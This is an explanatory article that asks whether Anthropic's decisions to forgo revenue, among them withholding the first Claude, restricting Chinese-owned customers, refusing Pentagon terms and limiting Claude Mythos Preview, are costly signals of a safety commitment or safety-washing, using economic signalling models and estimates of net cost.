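# Anthropic's forgone revenue as evidence of its commitment to safety

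## Anthropic, the charge of safety-washing, and the decisions in dispute

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops and sells the Claude models. Several times since 2022, it has turned down revenue or held back a product, citing safety or some wider principle. Supporters cite these decisions as evidence that the company means what it says about the dangers of AI. They see the decisions as what economists call costly signals, observable acts that reveal a hidden trait because they would not benefit those who lack it. Critics suspect Anthropic of safety-washing. They reply that the decisions cost little, improved the company's reputation enough to make up for the cost, or did nothing about what they see as the larger problem, that Anthropic keeps building more powerful systems.

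### The company and its revenue

In late 2020 Dario Amodei, then vice president for research at OpenAI, resigned with six senior colleagues, and in early 2021 they founded Anthropic. Seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, cites a person who spoke with Amodei at the time as saying that Amodei distrusted OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Amodei himself attributed the move to the co-founders' shared values and trust in one another, and declined to say whether he had distrusted anyone at OpenAI.

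Anthropic's founders set out to build advanced AI even though they thought it could be catastrophically dangerous. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a laboratory that wants to study either needs frontier models, the most capable that exist. It also concedes that this research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. Restraint therefore had a place in Anthropic's justification from early on. If a firm never holds anything back, it is hard to tell whether it builds frontier models for safety or for money.

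Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The seven co-founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of stockholder votes on other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Amodei told Perrigo that the company mostly runs its business normally, and that the structure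 frees it to do the right thing when a sale affects outsiders who never agreed to it. The legal form allows Anthropic to sacrifice profit but does not specify when it should.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at an offer price of $83. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that the offering raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

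Enterprises accounted for roughly 80% of Anthropic's business in February 2026, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Raises $30 Billion at a $380 Billion Valuation*. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports from the prospectus that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over the year to 30 September 2026, about 250 of them at least $10 million. Usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of the year, and much of Anthropic's revenue carries no long-term commitment, so a large customer that loses confidence in the company can often cut its spending quickly.

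Anthropic's revenue is given either as a run rate or as reported revenue. A run rate is a projection, typically calculated by multiplying the company's most recent month of revenue by twelve, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains. Reported revenue is what the company earned over a past period. The run rates below come from Anthropic's announcements of new funding. The reported figures come from its prospectus, by way of Franzen and of Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

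| Period | Revenue | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | over $5 billion a year | run rate | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | $14 billion a year | run rate | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion a year | run rate | Anthropic |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | reported | Franzen |
| July to September 2026 | $17 billion | reported | Nolan |

Some commentators distrusted the run rates because Anthropic was their only source. Willison thought this unreasonable, since lying to investors in a funding announcement would be securities fraud and the prospectus would soon reveal it. The prospectus has since confirmed his view. Nolan gives reported revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion annualized, close to the run rate Anthropic announced in May.

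Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that any estimate of what a decision cost the company has to use revenue from the time of the decision. A loss of $500 million in annual sales would have been about a tenth of the run rate in August 2025 and about one percent by May 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $500 million in under three days.

### What safety-washing means

Safety-washing is misleading people into thinking that a company or product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for the company. The term is modeled on *greenwashing*. *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (for a movement that uses quantitative methods to work out how to do the most good), traces the older term to hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment. This also saved the hotels money on laundry, and Jay Westerveld, who coined *greenwashing*,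 concluded that the real aim of such gestures was often profit.

Everything on the hotel's towel notice could have been true, since guests who reused their towels did save water. But the notice misled them about the hotel's motive and about how much it was doing for the environment. An accusation of washing can therefore be right even when the act took place, so Anthropic would answer only part of it by showing that it refused a customer.

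*Beware safety-washing* also lists ways an AI company might safety-wash. The company could concentrate on whichever idea of safety suits it. It could use the word "safety" for other qualities the public likes in a chatbot, such as freedom from bias. It could set up a safety team and feature it in publicity, but give it little power. One harm the post describes is a weaker incentive to do real safety work, because a company that can win public approval by claiming to be safe has less reason to pay for that work.

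The one-word spelling, "safetywashing", also has a narrower use. Richard Ren and colleagues used it in the title of a 2024 paper on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. They found that scores on many "safety" benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Their complaint concerns measurement and applies to academic researchers as much as to companies, while the dispute over Anthropic is about the company's motives and priorities.

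### The charge and the defence

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, comes close to accusing Anthropic of safety-washing without using the word. In February 2026, Anthropic decided to rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Khlaaf responded that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, because the veneer no longer served its interests. She also argues that Anthropic has always focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from the chatbots people already use. The institute's account of her criticism mentions the misuse of Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to write malware. This second criticism matches the first tactic in *Beware safety-washing*, choosing a convenient idea of safety.

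Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a milder criticism to Perrigo in 2024. He worried that companies' safety commitments were voluntary, part of a process that "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and he wanted governments to set the thresholds. He did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith or object to companies publishing safety policies. Other critics in Perrigo's profile grant that Anthropic does important safety research but object that its frontier models still intensify competition among AI companies, an objection that refusing occasional contracts does not address.

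Anthropic's defenders point to its conduct. Perrigo writes that many people in the AI safety community found Amodei more credible than rivals who gave similar warnings, because they took his decision to withhold Claude in 2022 as a signal that he put safety above money and acclaim. Common Dreams reported that when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, several of its employees, other technology experts and critics of the Trump administration praised Amodei for "standing on principle". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, defended the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview that April on practical grounds. He noted that the model had already found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and wrote that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

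Anthropic's own account of its strategy complicates the defence. Jack Clark, a co-founder and then its policy chief, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet is to show that "a safer technology makes more money". He meant this as grounds for optimism, but it also supports the critics' case, because if restraint is profitable, a firm that cared only about money would practise it too. The company's emphasis also seems to shift with its audience. In his statement on the Pentagon dispute, Amodei stressed that Anthropic had acted against its own short-term interest. Mowshowitz, reading the prospectus eight months later, thought the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety and trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He assumes the willingness exists, but a less friendly reader could take the prospectus as more candid than the statement, since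 a prospectus carries legal liability.

### The decisions

Five decisions come up repeatedly in this argument. The earliest was Amodei's decision to hold back the first version of Claude, when the company had about 50 employees. Anthropic says it trained that version in the spring of 2022, while Perrigo dates both the end of training and Amodei's decision to the summer. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the decision. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023 and said that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed by then.

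Before Anthropic introduced its rule on Chinese ownership, its terms already forbade use of Claude from within China and certain other countries, but companies from those countries kept gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that route by also restricting customers based on who owns them. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described this change as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China.

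Anthropic promoted its pledge to keep advertisements out of Claude with a television spot that mocked competitors for putting ads into their chatbots, according to Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026). In the written pledge, *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic leaves itself room to revisit the policy if it needs to, and promises to be open about why.

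The military was already using Claude when Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon arose. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) that these uses included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The contracts had never included mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. The department now insisted on "any lawful use". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called this a commonsense request and said that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic faced a Friday deadline, with its contract at stake. Amodei refused the demand but did not end the talks. He left open the possibility of accepting autonomous weapons in the future,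 saying that they might prove critical to national defence and that Anthropic had offered to help make the technology reliable enough.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium it had assembled to find and fix weaknesses in existing software. It also published a 244-page model card, the technical report that normally accompanies a product launch. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card without selling the model, and that it announced no plans for a commercial release.

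| Date | Decision | What Anthropic gave up | Reason it stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Kept the first Claude unreleased | A public launch ahead of ChatGPT | Safety research came first, according to Anthropic; Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted to avoid setting off a race |
| 4 September 2025 | Barred customers under the control of companies from China and other unsupported regions, including any in which such companies own more than 50% | Sales to those customers anywhere in the world; Amodei later spoke of several hundred million dollars from cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party | Governments could compel such firms to share data or help intelligence services; the firms could also use Claude to build competing models |
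| 4 February 2026 | Pledged to keep advertisements out of Claude | Advertising income from Claude's users | Advertising would give Anthropic incentives that work against being helpful to users |
| 26 February 2026 | Refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Work for the Pentagon, which threatened to remove Claude from its systems | Mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values; current AI is too unreliable for such weapons |
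| 7 April 2026 | Restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners | General sales of a model that outperformed everything it then sold | The software industry needed time to prepare for a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws |

Anthropic's stated reasons for these decisions cover more than safety. Fear of a race, the unreliability of AI in weapons and the hacking ability of Mythos all concern what the technology might do. The rule on Chinese ownership rests mainly on national security, the surveillance limit on civil liberties and the advertising pledge on the interests of Claude's users. Someone could believe all of these explanations and still conclude that only some of the decisions are evidence of how Anthropic would behave if safety and profit directly conflicted.

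## How a costly signal works and when it fails

Any AI company can announce that it puts safety first. It can do so just as easily whether the claim is true or false, so economists call such an announcement cheap talk. A costly signal is supposed to be more convincing. In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence used the example of hiring to work out how costly a signal has to be, and for whom.

### Spence's job market

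An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be and may not find out until some time after hiring. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what the employer can infer from things applicants choose, such as their education. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. These costs include effort and unpleasantness as well as money.

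Suppose the employer believes that applicants with at least a certain amount of education, y*, are worth 2 and all others are worth 1, and sets wages to match. Education beyond y* doesn't raise the wage, and neither does any amount short of it, so each applicant gets either y* or none. An applicant who doesn't study ends up with 1. A less productive applicant who studies ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than 1 if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant who studies ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. If the employer sets y* between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants study, and the employer's belief turns out to be correct. At y* = 1.5, for example, studying leaves less productive applicants with 0.5 and more productive ones with 1.25.

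In this example, education doesn't make anyone more productive. It informs the employer only because it costs the less productive group twice as much as the more productive one. Spence calls this difference his critical assumption. Without it, everyone would respond to the wage offer in the same way and the employer would learn nothing. Raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 makes the signal much more expensive for the people who send it but doesn't sort the two groups any better.

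Biologists reached a similar idea independently. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed that a handicap such as the peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because weak birds cannot sustain it. In 1990, Alan Grafen showed mathematically that such signals can be stable when they are a greater burden on weaker animals.

Spence also found stable outcomes in which a signal is useless. Suppose the employer assumes that anyone below y* is worth 1, and treats those at or above it as an ordinary mixture of the two groups. If the groups are equally large and y* is below 0.5, everybody studies. The employer learns nothing from this, but applicants keep studying because anyone who stopped would be taken for unproductive. A safety policy that every leading AI company publishes could work the same way. A company without one might look reckless, but having one would be little evidence of how seriously the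 company takes it.

### Two kinds of firm

The same reasoning applies to a company that turns down a profitable sale. Imagine two kinds of firm that look identical from outside. A committed firm values the restraint for itself and would accept some loss for the sake of it. A reputation-seeking firm shows restraint only when looking safe earns back the cost. Three quantities determine what each firm does:

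- F is the profit the firm gives up by declining the sale.
- B is the reward it earns if its audience concludes that it is committed, for example through new customers or easier recruitment.
- v is the value that a committed firm places on the restraint, expressed in money. For a reputation-seeking firm it is zero.

The committed firm declines the sale if B + v is at least F, which is the same as saying that F − v ≤ B. The reputation-seeking firm declines it if B is at least F. The signal separates, meaning that only committed firms send it, when both

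F − v ≤ B and B < F.

If B is at least F, both kinds of firm decline the sale, so declining doesn't distinguish them. Conviction lowers the effective cost of declining for the committed firm, as ability lowers the cost of education in Spence's example. Spence allows for this in a footnote, where he observes that enjoying education simply reduces its cost.

Take a sale with F = 300 and a committed firm with v = 250, both in millions of dollars.

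| Reward B | Committed firm's gain from declining (B + v − F) | Reputation-seeking firm's gain from declining (B − F) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −30 | −280 | Neither firm declines |
| 100 | 50 | −200 | Only the committed firm declines, so the signal separates |
| 400 | 350 | 100 | Both decline, so the signal pools |

At B = 100, the committed firm loses $200 million in cash and still considers itself better off. An observer who knew F and B could infer how much the firm values restraint. If it knowingly gives up $300 million to gain $100 million, it must value the restraint at $200 million or more, since otherwise it would have made the sale. In general, the act shows that v is at least F − B, the firm's net cost. So the size of the sacrifice does matter somewhat. A firm that gives up $3 million for a reward of $1 million has also separated itself from firms with no commitment,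 but it has shown only that it values restraint at $2 million or more, which is weak evidence of what it would do with billions at stake. A firm that gives up $3 billion in sales and gains $3.5 billion in goodwill has not shown that it values restraint at all.

In the row with B = 20, the committed firm values restraint at $250 million but still takes the sale because the sale is worth more. Observers who treat every accepted contract as proof of bad faith would misjudge this firm.

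The row with B = 400 is less stable than it looks, because an audience that notices everyone declining such sales will stop giving the full reward. Suppose half of all firms are committed and the reward is proportional to the audience's confidence, so that 75% confidence in a firm's commitment earns it 75% of 400, or 300. If every firm declined, confidence would stay at 50% and the reward would be only 200, so reputation-seeking firms would start taking the sale again. The market settles when one in three reputation-seeking firms declines. Seeing a firm decline then raises an observer's confidence from 50% to 75%, so declining is still evidence of commitment, though weaker than it would be without imitation. If 90% of firms were committed to begin with, the reward would stay above 300 even with every firm declining, so all of them would decline and the observer would learn nothing.

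A firm also has to decide before it knows how its audience will respond, so F and B in these conditions are the amounts it expects. A reputation-seeking firm that expected $400 million in goodwill and received $100 million will have made a real loss, and its accounts will look like those of a committed firm. The reverse can happen when a committed firm expects a loss but gains many new customers. Later accounts are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to what a firm expected.

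Anthropic's situation differs from Spence's model in two ways that make the evidence harder to interpret. Spence considered only people who enter a market so rarely that they have no reason to invest in a reputation for honest signalling. Anthropic makes decisions of this kind repeatedly, before the same customers, recruits and officials, so its B includes the future value of the reputation it earns now. Spence's employer also learns over time how productive its workers are, and corrects any mistaken belief about what education shows. People judging an AI company's commitment rarely get such a correction, because they would need to watch a serious conflict between safety and profit closely enough to see which the company chose.

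### Separating firms by the wrong trait

The model assumes that the two firms face the same F and B and differ only in conviction. Real companies differ in all three, so a costly act can sort them by something other than conviction.

Advertising is the classic example. Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that an expensive campaign can inform buyers even if the advertisements contain no facts, provided that people can judge the product only by using it. The maker of a good product expects customers to return and their later purchases to pay for the campaign. The maker of a bad product would lose money on the same campaign because each customer buys only once. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts built a formal model of this in 1986, in which a firm can signal through its prices as well as its advertising. In this account, conspicuous spending separates good products from bad ones, but the firm spends because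 it expects to get the money back. A buyer can therefore infer that the product is good, but not that its maker is virtuous.

A company that is indifferent to safety may still give up revenue to attract customers, much as it would pay for advertising. Imagine two such AI companies. One sells to banks, which pay well for a cautious supplier, so its B is 400. The other sells to teenagers, who don't care about caution, so its B is 50. If each has to give up 300, only the company that sells to banks will do it. An observer could correctly infer something about its customers, but not about its values. Spence notes that the cost of a signal may be linked to one ability and not to another, so education can be informative for some jobs and useless for others. Similarly, a firm might turn down lucrative surveillance work because its leaders care about civil liberties. That would be good evidence of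 that concern, but much weaker evidence about how the firm would handle a dangerous model.

A profitable signal can also be informative if sending it would lose money for a company that lacks the quality being signalled. Suppose a promise never to release an untested model would cost 100 for a company that already tests its models thoroughly, and 300 for a company with no testing programme. If customers reward the promise with 200, only the company that tests will make it, coming out 100 ahead, and customers will be right to infer that it tests its models. Critics of Anthropic often argue that a decision was profitable. That is a good objection to a claim of sacrifice, but to show that the decision carried no information, they would have to show that it would also have been profitable for a less careful competitor.

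### Sunk costs and tied hands

Political scientists took up signalling to study how governments make threats and promises believable. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways of doing this. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that audiences at home will punish the leader for breaking. Sunk costs are lost whatever happens next, whereas tying hands costs nothing if the commitment is never tested.

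A company that turns away a customer sinks a cost, at least once the customer has signed with someone else. Publishing a pledge ties its hands, and how tightly depends on the penalty for breaking the pledge. Using the numbers from the earlier example, suppose a firm can earn B = 100 by promising now to decline a sale worth F = 300 that is sure to come up later, and that breaking the promise would cost it K in lost trust. A reputation-seeking firm that makes the promise and then breaks it ends up with 100 + 300 − K, compared with 300 if it had never promised. It will therefore make a promise it intends to break whenever K is less than 100, so the pledge is informative only if breaking it costs more than the firm earned by making it. If K = 60, the firm gains 40 from the false promise. If K = 150, it would lose 50, so it makes no promise, while the committed firm with v = 250 still makes the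 promise and keeps it.

Exit clauses lower K. Anthropic's pledge to keep advertisements out of Claude lets the company change the policy if it explains why, so it binds the company less than an unconditional promise would. A pledge is also uninformative if the firm never expects to be tempted to break it, because even a firm with no commitment could then make it safely.

Real actions often combine both mechanisms. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army costs money whatever the outcome, and also improves the chance of winning a war, which changes what the government will want to do later. Governments sometimes bluff in his model, unlike in models with only sunk costs or only tied hands. Similarly, a company that publicly refuses a contract on principle loses the revenue and also makes it more embarrassing to accept the same terms next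 year.

### Signals and evidence

A signal works only if the receiver sees it. An applicant's education cannot affect the wage if the employer never learns of it, however much time and money it took. But the sender does not have to intend it as a signal. Spence remarks that people acquiring an education need not think of themselves as signalling. They respond to the wages on offer, and employers infer their productivity from their education.

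Evidence is a broader category than signals. A private act that someone uncovers years later was not a signal when it took place, but it can still reveal a good deal about the person or firm responsible. It can even reveal more than a public act, because a firm that expects nobody to find out cannot be acting for the reward. In the case of B = 400, both kinds of firm declined the sale. Suppose now that each sees only a one-in-five chance of discovery, so the expected reward falls to 80. That is too little for the reputation-seeking firm, which takes the sale, but the committed firm still declines because 80 + 250 is more than 300. Secrecy has therefore changed declining the sale from a pooling act into a separating one. If a firm was certain that its restraint would remain secret, the reward drops out altogether, and anyone who later uncovers the restraint can conclude that v was at least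 F.

OpenAI's exit agreements show how a costly signal can work for an individual. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) describes a non-disparagement clause that put departing employees' vested shares at risk if they broke it. Vox revealed the clause in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, had given up his shares so that the agreement would not bind him. He could not count on public praise for this, so his decision is strong evidence of how much he valued the freedom to speak. The clause was also evidence about OpenAI that the company had not chosen to disclose. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision.

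How a private act comes to light also affects its value as evidence. A leak or a court order may expose a company's bad decisions along with its good ones, whereas a company that tells the story itself can choose the decisions that reflect well on it. It may also have expected to tell the story from the start. In that case the chance of discovery was never small, and the act was closer to an ordinary signal with a delayed reward. How much Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 shows about its commitment to safety therefore depends partly on what the company then expected outsiders to learn.

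### *Decoding Intentions* and the quarrel at OpenAI

In October 2023 *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI companies and named Anthropic as an example. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it mainly for policymakers who need to reveal their own intentions and judge those of others. Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time.

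The paper uses four mechanisms that the political scientist Kai Quek developed by extending Fearon's pair. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that sunk costs and tied hands differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four mechanisms, and Quek calls the two new ones installment costs and reducible costs. For example, after the United States sinks the cost of building a nuclear base abroad, it incurs installment costs by maintaining the base each year. The examples below come from CSET.

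| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for backing down | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the outset | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
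| Reducible costs | At the outset | Yes, the sender can offset them later | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will lose something if it backs down or fails to deliver. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, because the sender bears sunk costs even if it keeps its word. It also omits Spence's central condition, that the signal must be less costly for senders with the desirable trait. A company's signal could therefore meet CSET's definition even if a cynical competitor would be willing to send it too.

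The paper's case study of companies compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a system card for its GPT-4 model, which described the model's risks and the tests the company had run on it. Researchers thought well of the card, but the paper judges it less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. After that launch, competitors rushed to catch up, and Google created a fast track through its internal reviews. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* highlights the paper's concern that ChatGPT may have set off a "race to the bottom" in AI safety. OpenAI had not meant the launch as a statement about safety, but observers could still draw conclusions from it, and CSET warns that not all signals are intentional.

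The paper is more favorable to Anthropic than to OpenAI. As Orland (2023) reported for Ars Technica, it contrasts the launch of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision not to turn its technology into a product, which the company made to avoid feeding the excitement about AI. The paper classifies the delay as an installment cost and argues that holding Claude back, despite the possible loss of future revenue, made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible.

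The classification is reasonable, since a firm that holds back a product loses sales month by month. But Quek distinguishes installment costs that the sender cannot escape from those it might stop bearing, and he warns that the second kind creates its own credibility problem. A delayed release is the second kind, because the company can end its losses at any time by releasing the product. An observer in the middle of the delay could not have known how much revenue Anthropic would eventually give up.

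The paper's argument is weaker on motive. Its reading of the delay is plausible, but its signalling argument does not establish it. The paper states that Anthropic wanted to encourage responsible norms in the industry and was not trying to recover its losses through a larger market share later. If that is true, the delay was a sacrifice. But a costly signal is supposed to help an observer infer the motive, and the paper treats the motive as known. In the terms of the model, it assumes that v was large and that the firm was not counting on B. It does not compare what Anthropic gave up with what it could expect to gain by looking careful, so it gives no reason why a reputation-seeking firm would have acted differently.

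Altman objected to the paper on other grounds. Metz, Mickle and Isaac of *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that he had met Toner a few weeks earlier to discuss it, and had then written to colleagues that he had reprimanded her. He complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's approach, and called this dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, was investigating OpenAI's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work on how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of AI developers. Senior figures at OpenAI, including its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, then discussed whether she should leave the board. Sutskever soon joined Toner and other directors in dismissing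 Altman, who returned as chief executive within days.

The paper was a factor in that crisis, though probably not the cause. According to Hetzner, Toner said in 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her out after the paper appeared. She also said that the board was already seriously discussing firing him by then, because over several years its members had stopped believing what he told them. Fortune (2026) reported that when she testified in 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, she named Sutskever's own concerns about Altman as a starting point and spoke of "a pattern of behavior".

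The quarrel is evidence about B. The chief executive of Anthropic's largest competitor thought that an unfavourable comparison on safety in a little-read policy paper could do his company real harm. He was worried partly because the criticism came from one of his own directors, so his reaction overstates how much an outsider's judgement would matter. Even so, it suggests that by late 2023 a reputation for safety had some value to an AI company, and that a firm with no commitment to safety might have had reason to pay for that reputation.

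### Tests of signalling in practice

Quek also tested how people respond to the four mechanisms in controlled experiments. Compared with a free signal, sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made a sender more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. These results describe what observers believe, which may differ from what is true. They are mildly worrying for anyone trying to judge a company, because they suggest that a large visible expense impresses people, whereas the test under Spence's theory is whether an insincere sender would have paid it too.

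To find out whether a signal is accurate, a researcher has to track how its senders behave afterwards. Caroline Flammer did this in *Corporate Green Bonds* (2021), a study of companies that borrow money and promise to spend it on climate-friendly projects. A company might issue such a bond to show a sincere commitment to the environment, or as greenwashing. If greenwashing were the main motive, the issuers' environmental record should not improve after they received the money.

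Flammer measured the stock market's reaction to the announcement of each bond, then compared the issuers' later environmental performance with that of similar companies that had not issued green bonds. Share prices rose on the announcements, and rose more for first-time issuers and for bonds certified by an independent third party. In the following years the issuers received better environmental ratings and cut their carbon dioxide emissions. Long-term investors and investors with environmental aims also came to own more of the issuers' shares. Flammer concluded that the pattern was more consistent with signalling than with greenwashing.

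The rise in share prices means investors expected the bonds to benefit the issuers, so the signal was both profitable and, on average, honest. This fits the example of the company that already tests its models, because a firm with real environmental projects can issue a green bond more cheaply than a firm that would have to invent some. The study does not show that the bonds caused the improvement, but a signal can predict behaviour without causing it.

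This result is hard to apply to AI companies. Flammer could check the issuers' promises against their carbon dioxide emissions, and she had many companies to compare. Nobody has an equivalent measure of an AI company's commitment to safety, and Anthropic is a single firm that has made only a handful of relevant decisions. For each one, an outsider can usually only estimate what the company gave up and what it could expect in return.

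## What counts as forgone revenue

Forgone revenue is the sales a company would have made had it decided otherwise. If it turns away a customer that would have spent $300 million, its forgone revenue is $300 million, and headlines are likely to report that figure. Net cost is a better measure of the sacrifice. It is the profit the company gave up plus any other losses from the decision, minus everything the decision brought in. Only a net cost that the company expected to bear can distinguish a committed firm from one that gives up sales to gain a reputation. The net cost can be a small fraction of the refused sales, or several times larger than them if somebody punishes the company for refusing.

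### From refused sales to net cost

An AI company's main expense is compute, the chips and data centres that train and run its models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the prospectus that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15 cents per dollar of sales. At that rate, $300 million of sales would leave about $255 million. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a much lower ratio of a little over two dollars of revenue for every dollar of compute, but her figure covers all of Anthropic's compute, including what it uses to develop future models. The company would have paid for that research with or without the extra customer.

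A refusal may save Anthropic even less than 15 cents. Fried (2026) points out in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* that the company's compute contracts run for years and include minimum payments however little capacity it uses. If Anthropic has already committed to pay for the chips, turning a customer away saves almost nothing in the short run, so the company loses nearly the full $300 million.

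Holding back a product may only postpone sales. If a customer pays $100 million six months late, and the company could have earned 10% a year on the money, the delay costs about $5 million. It costs far more if the customer buys from a competitor in the meantime and stays. The competitor gains revenue, experience with that customer's work and a customer it can cite to other buyers. This loss of competitive position is hard to estimate for Anthropic because its customers can often leave quickly. A customer it refuses today might not have stayed five years anyway, and one that goes to OpenAI might come back.

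The revenue a company loses to penalties depends on how others react to its decisions. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the government designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of Anthropic's partners then switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a sale Anthropic had not refused. The judge also found that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism, and had failed to show that it would have done the same over the contract terms alone. Some of the loss may therefore have resulted from Anthropic's decision to speak out, which was separate from its decision to refuse the terms.

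### Expected and realized cost

As in the signalling model, the expected cost is what matters for judging motive. If a company saw a one-in-five chance that refusing a contract would bring a $1 billion penalty, its expected cost includes $200 million for that risk, whether or not the penalty comes. A penalty nobody foresaw adds no evidence of motive, however large it is.

Two days before Amodei's public refusal, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic's representatives that unless the company agreed, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with any federal agency. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, in which case it might have kept the sales. Amodei could not know which threat Hegseth would carry out, or whether a court would intervene. The District Court suspended the measures a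 month later and ruled largely in Anthropic's favour in August. It noted that its first order had limited the measures' immediate effects, so the loss Anthropic risked was probably larger than its loss so far.

A company that sticks to its decision once the losses become clear is in effect deciding again with better information. Sticking to it can then be stronger evidence of commitment to safety than the original refusal, provided the company could still have changed its mind.

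### Why scarce computing capacity matters

If a company has more orders than its chips can handle, it can turn one customer away and use the same chips for another. Turning away the first customer then costs the company little more than the difference between what the two would have paid.

Revenue is forgone only if customers would have bought more at the current price, as happens when a company rations usage. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* said that AI companies would currently rather limit each customer's usage than raise prices. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* attributes their reluctance to fierce competition for users, which makes raising prices risky.

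Anthropic was already citing a shortage of capacity in June 2025, when it cut the direct access of Windsurf, a coding company, to some Claude models. A DeepLearning.AI newsletter, *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, reports that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, had wanted to pay for full capacity. Anthropic said that it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan later said the main reason was that OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf, though limited computing resources had also played a part. The case shows that Anthropic was willing to refuse a paying customer for commercial reasons, but it is weak evidence of how severe the shortage was, because scarcity was a convenient reason to give for shutting out a rival.

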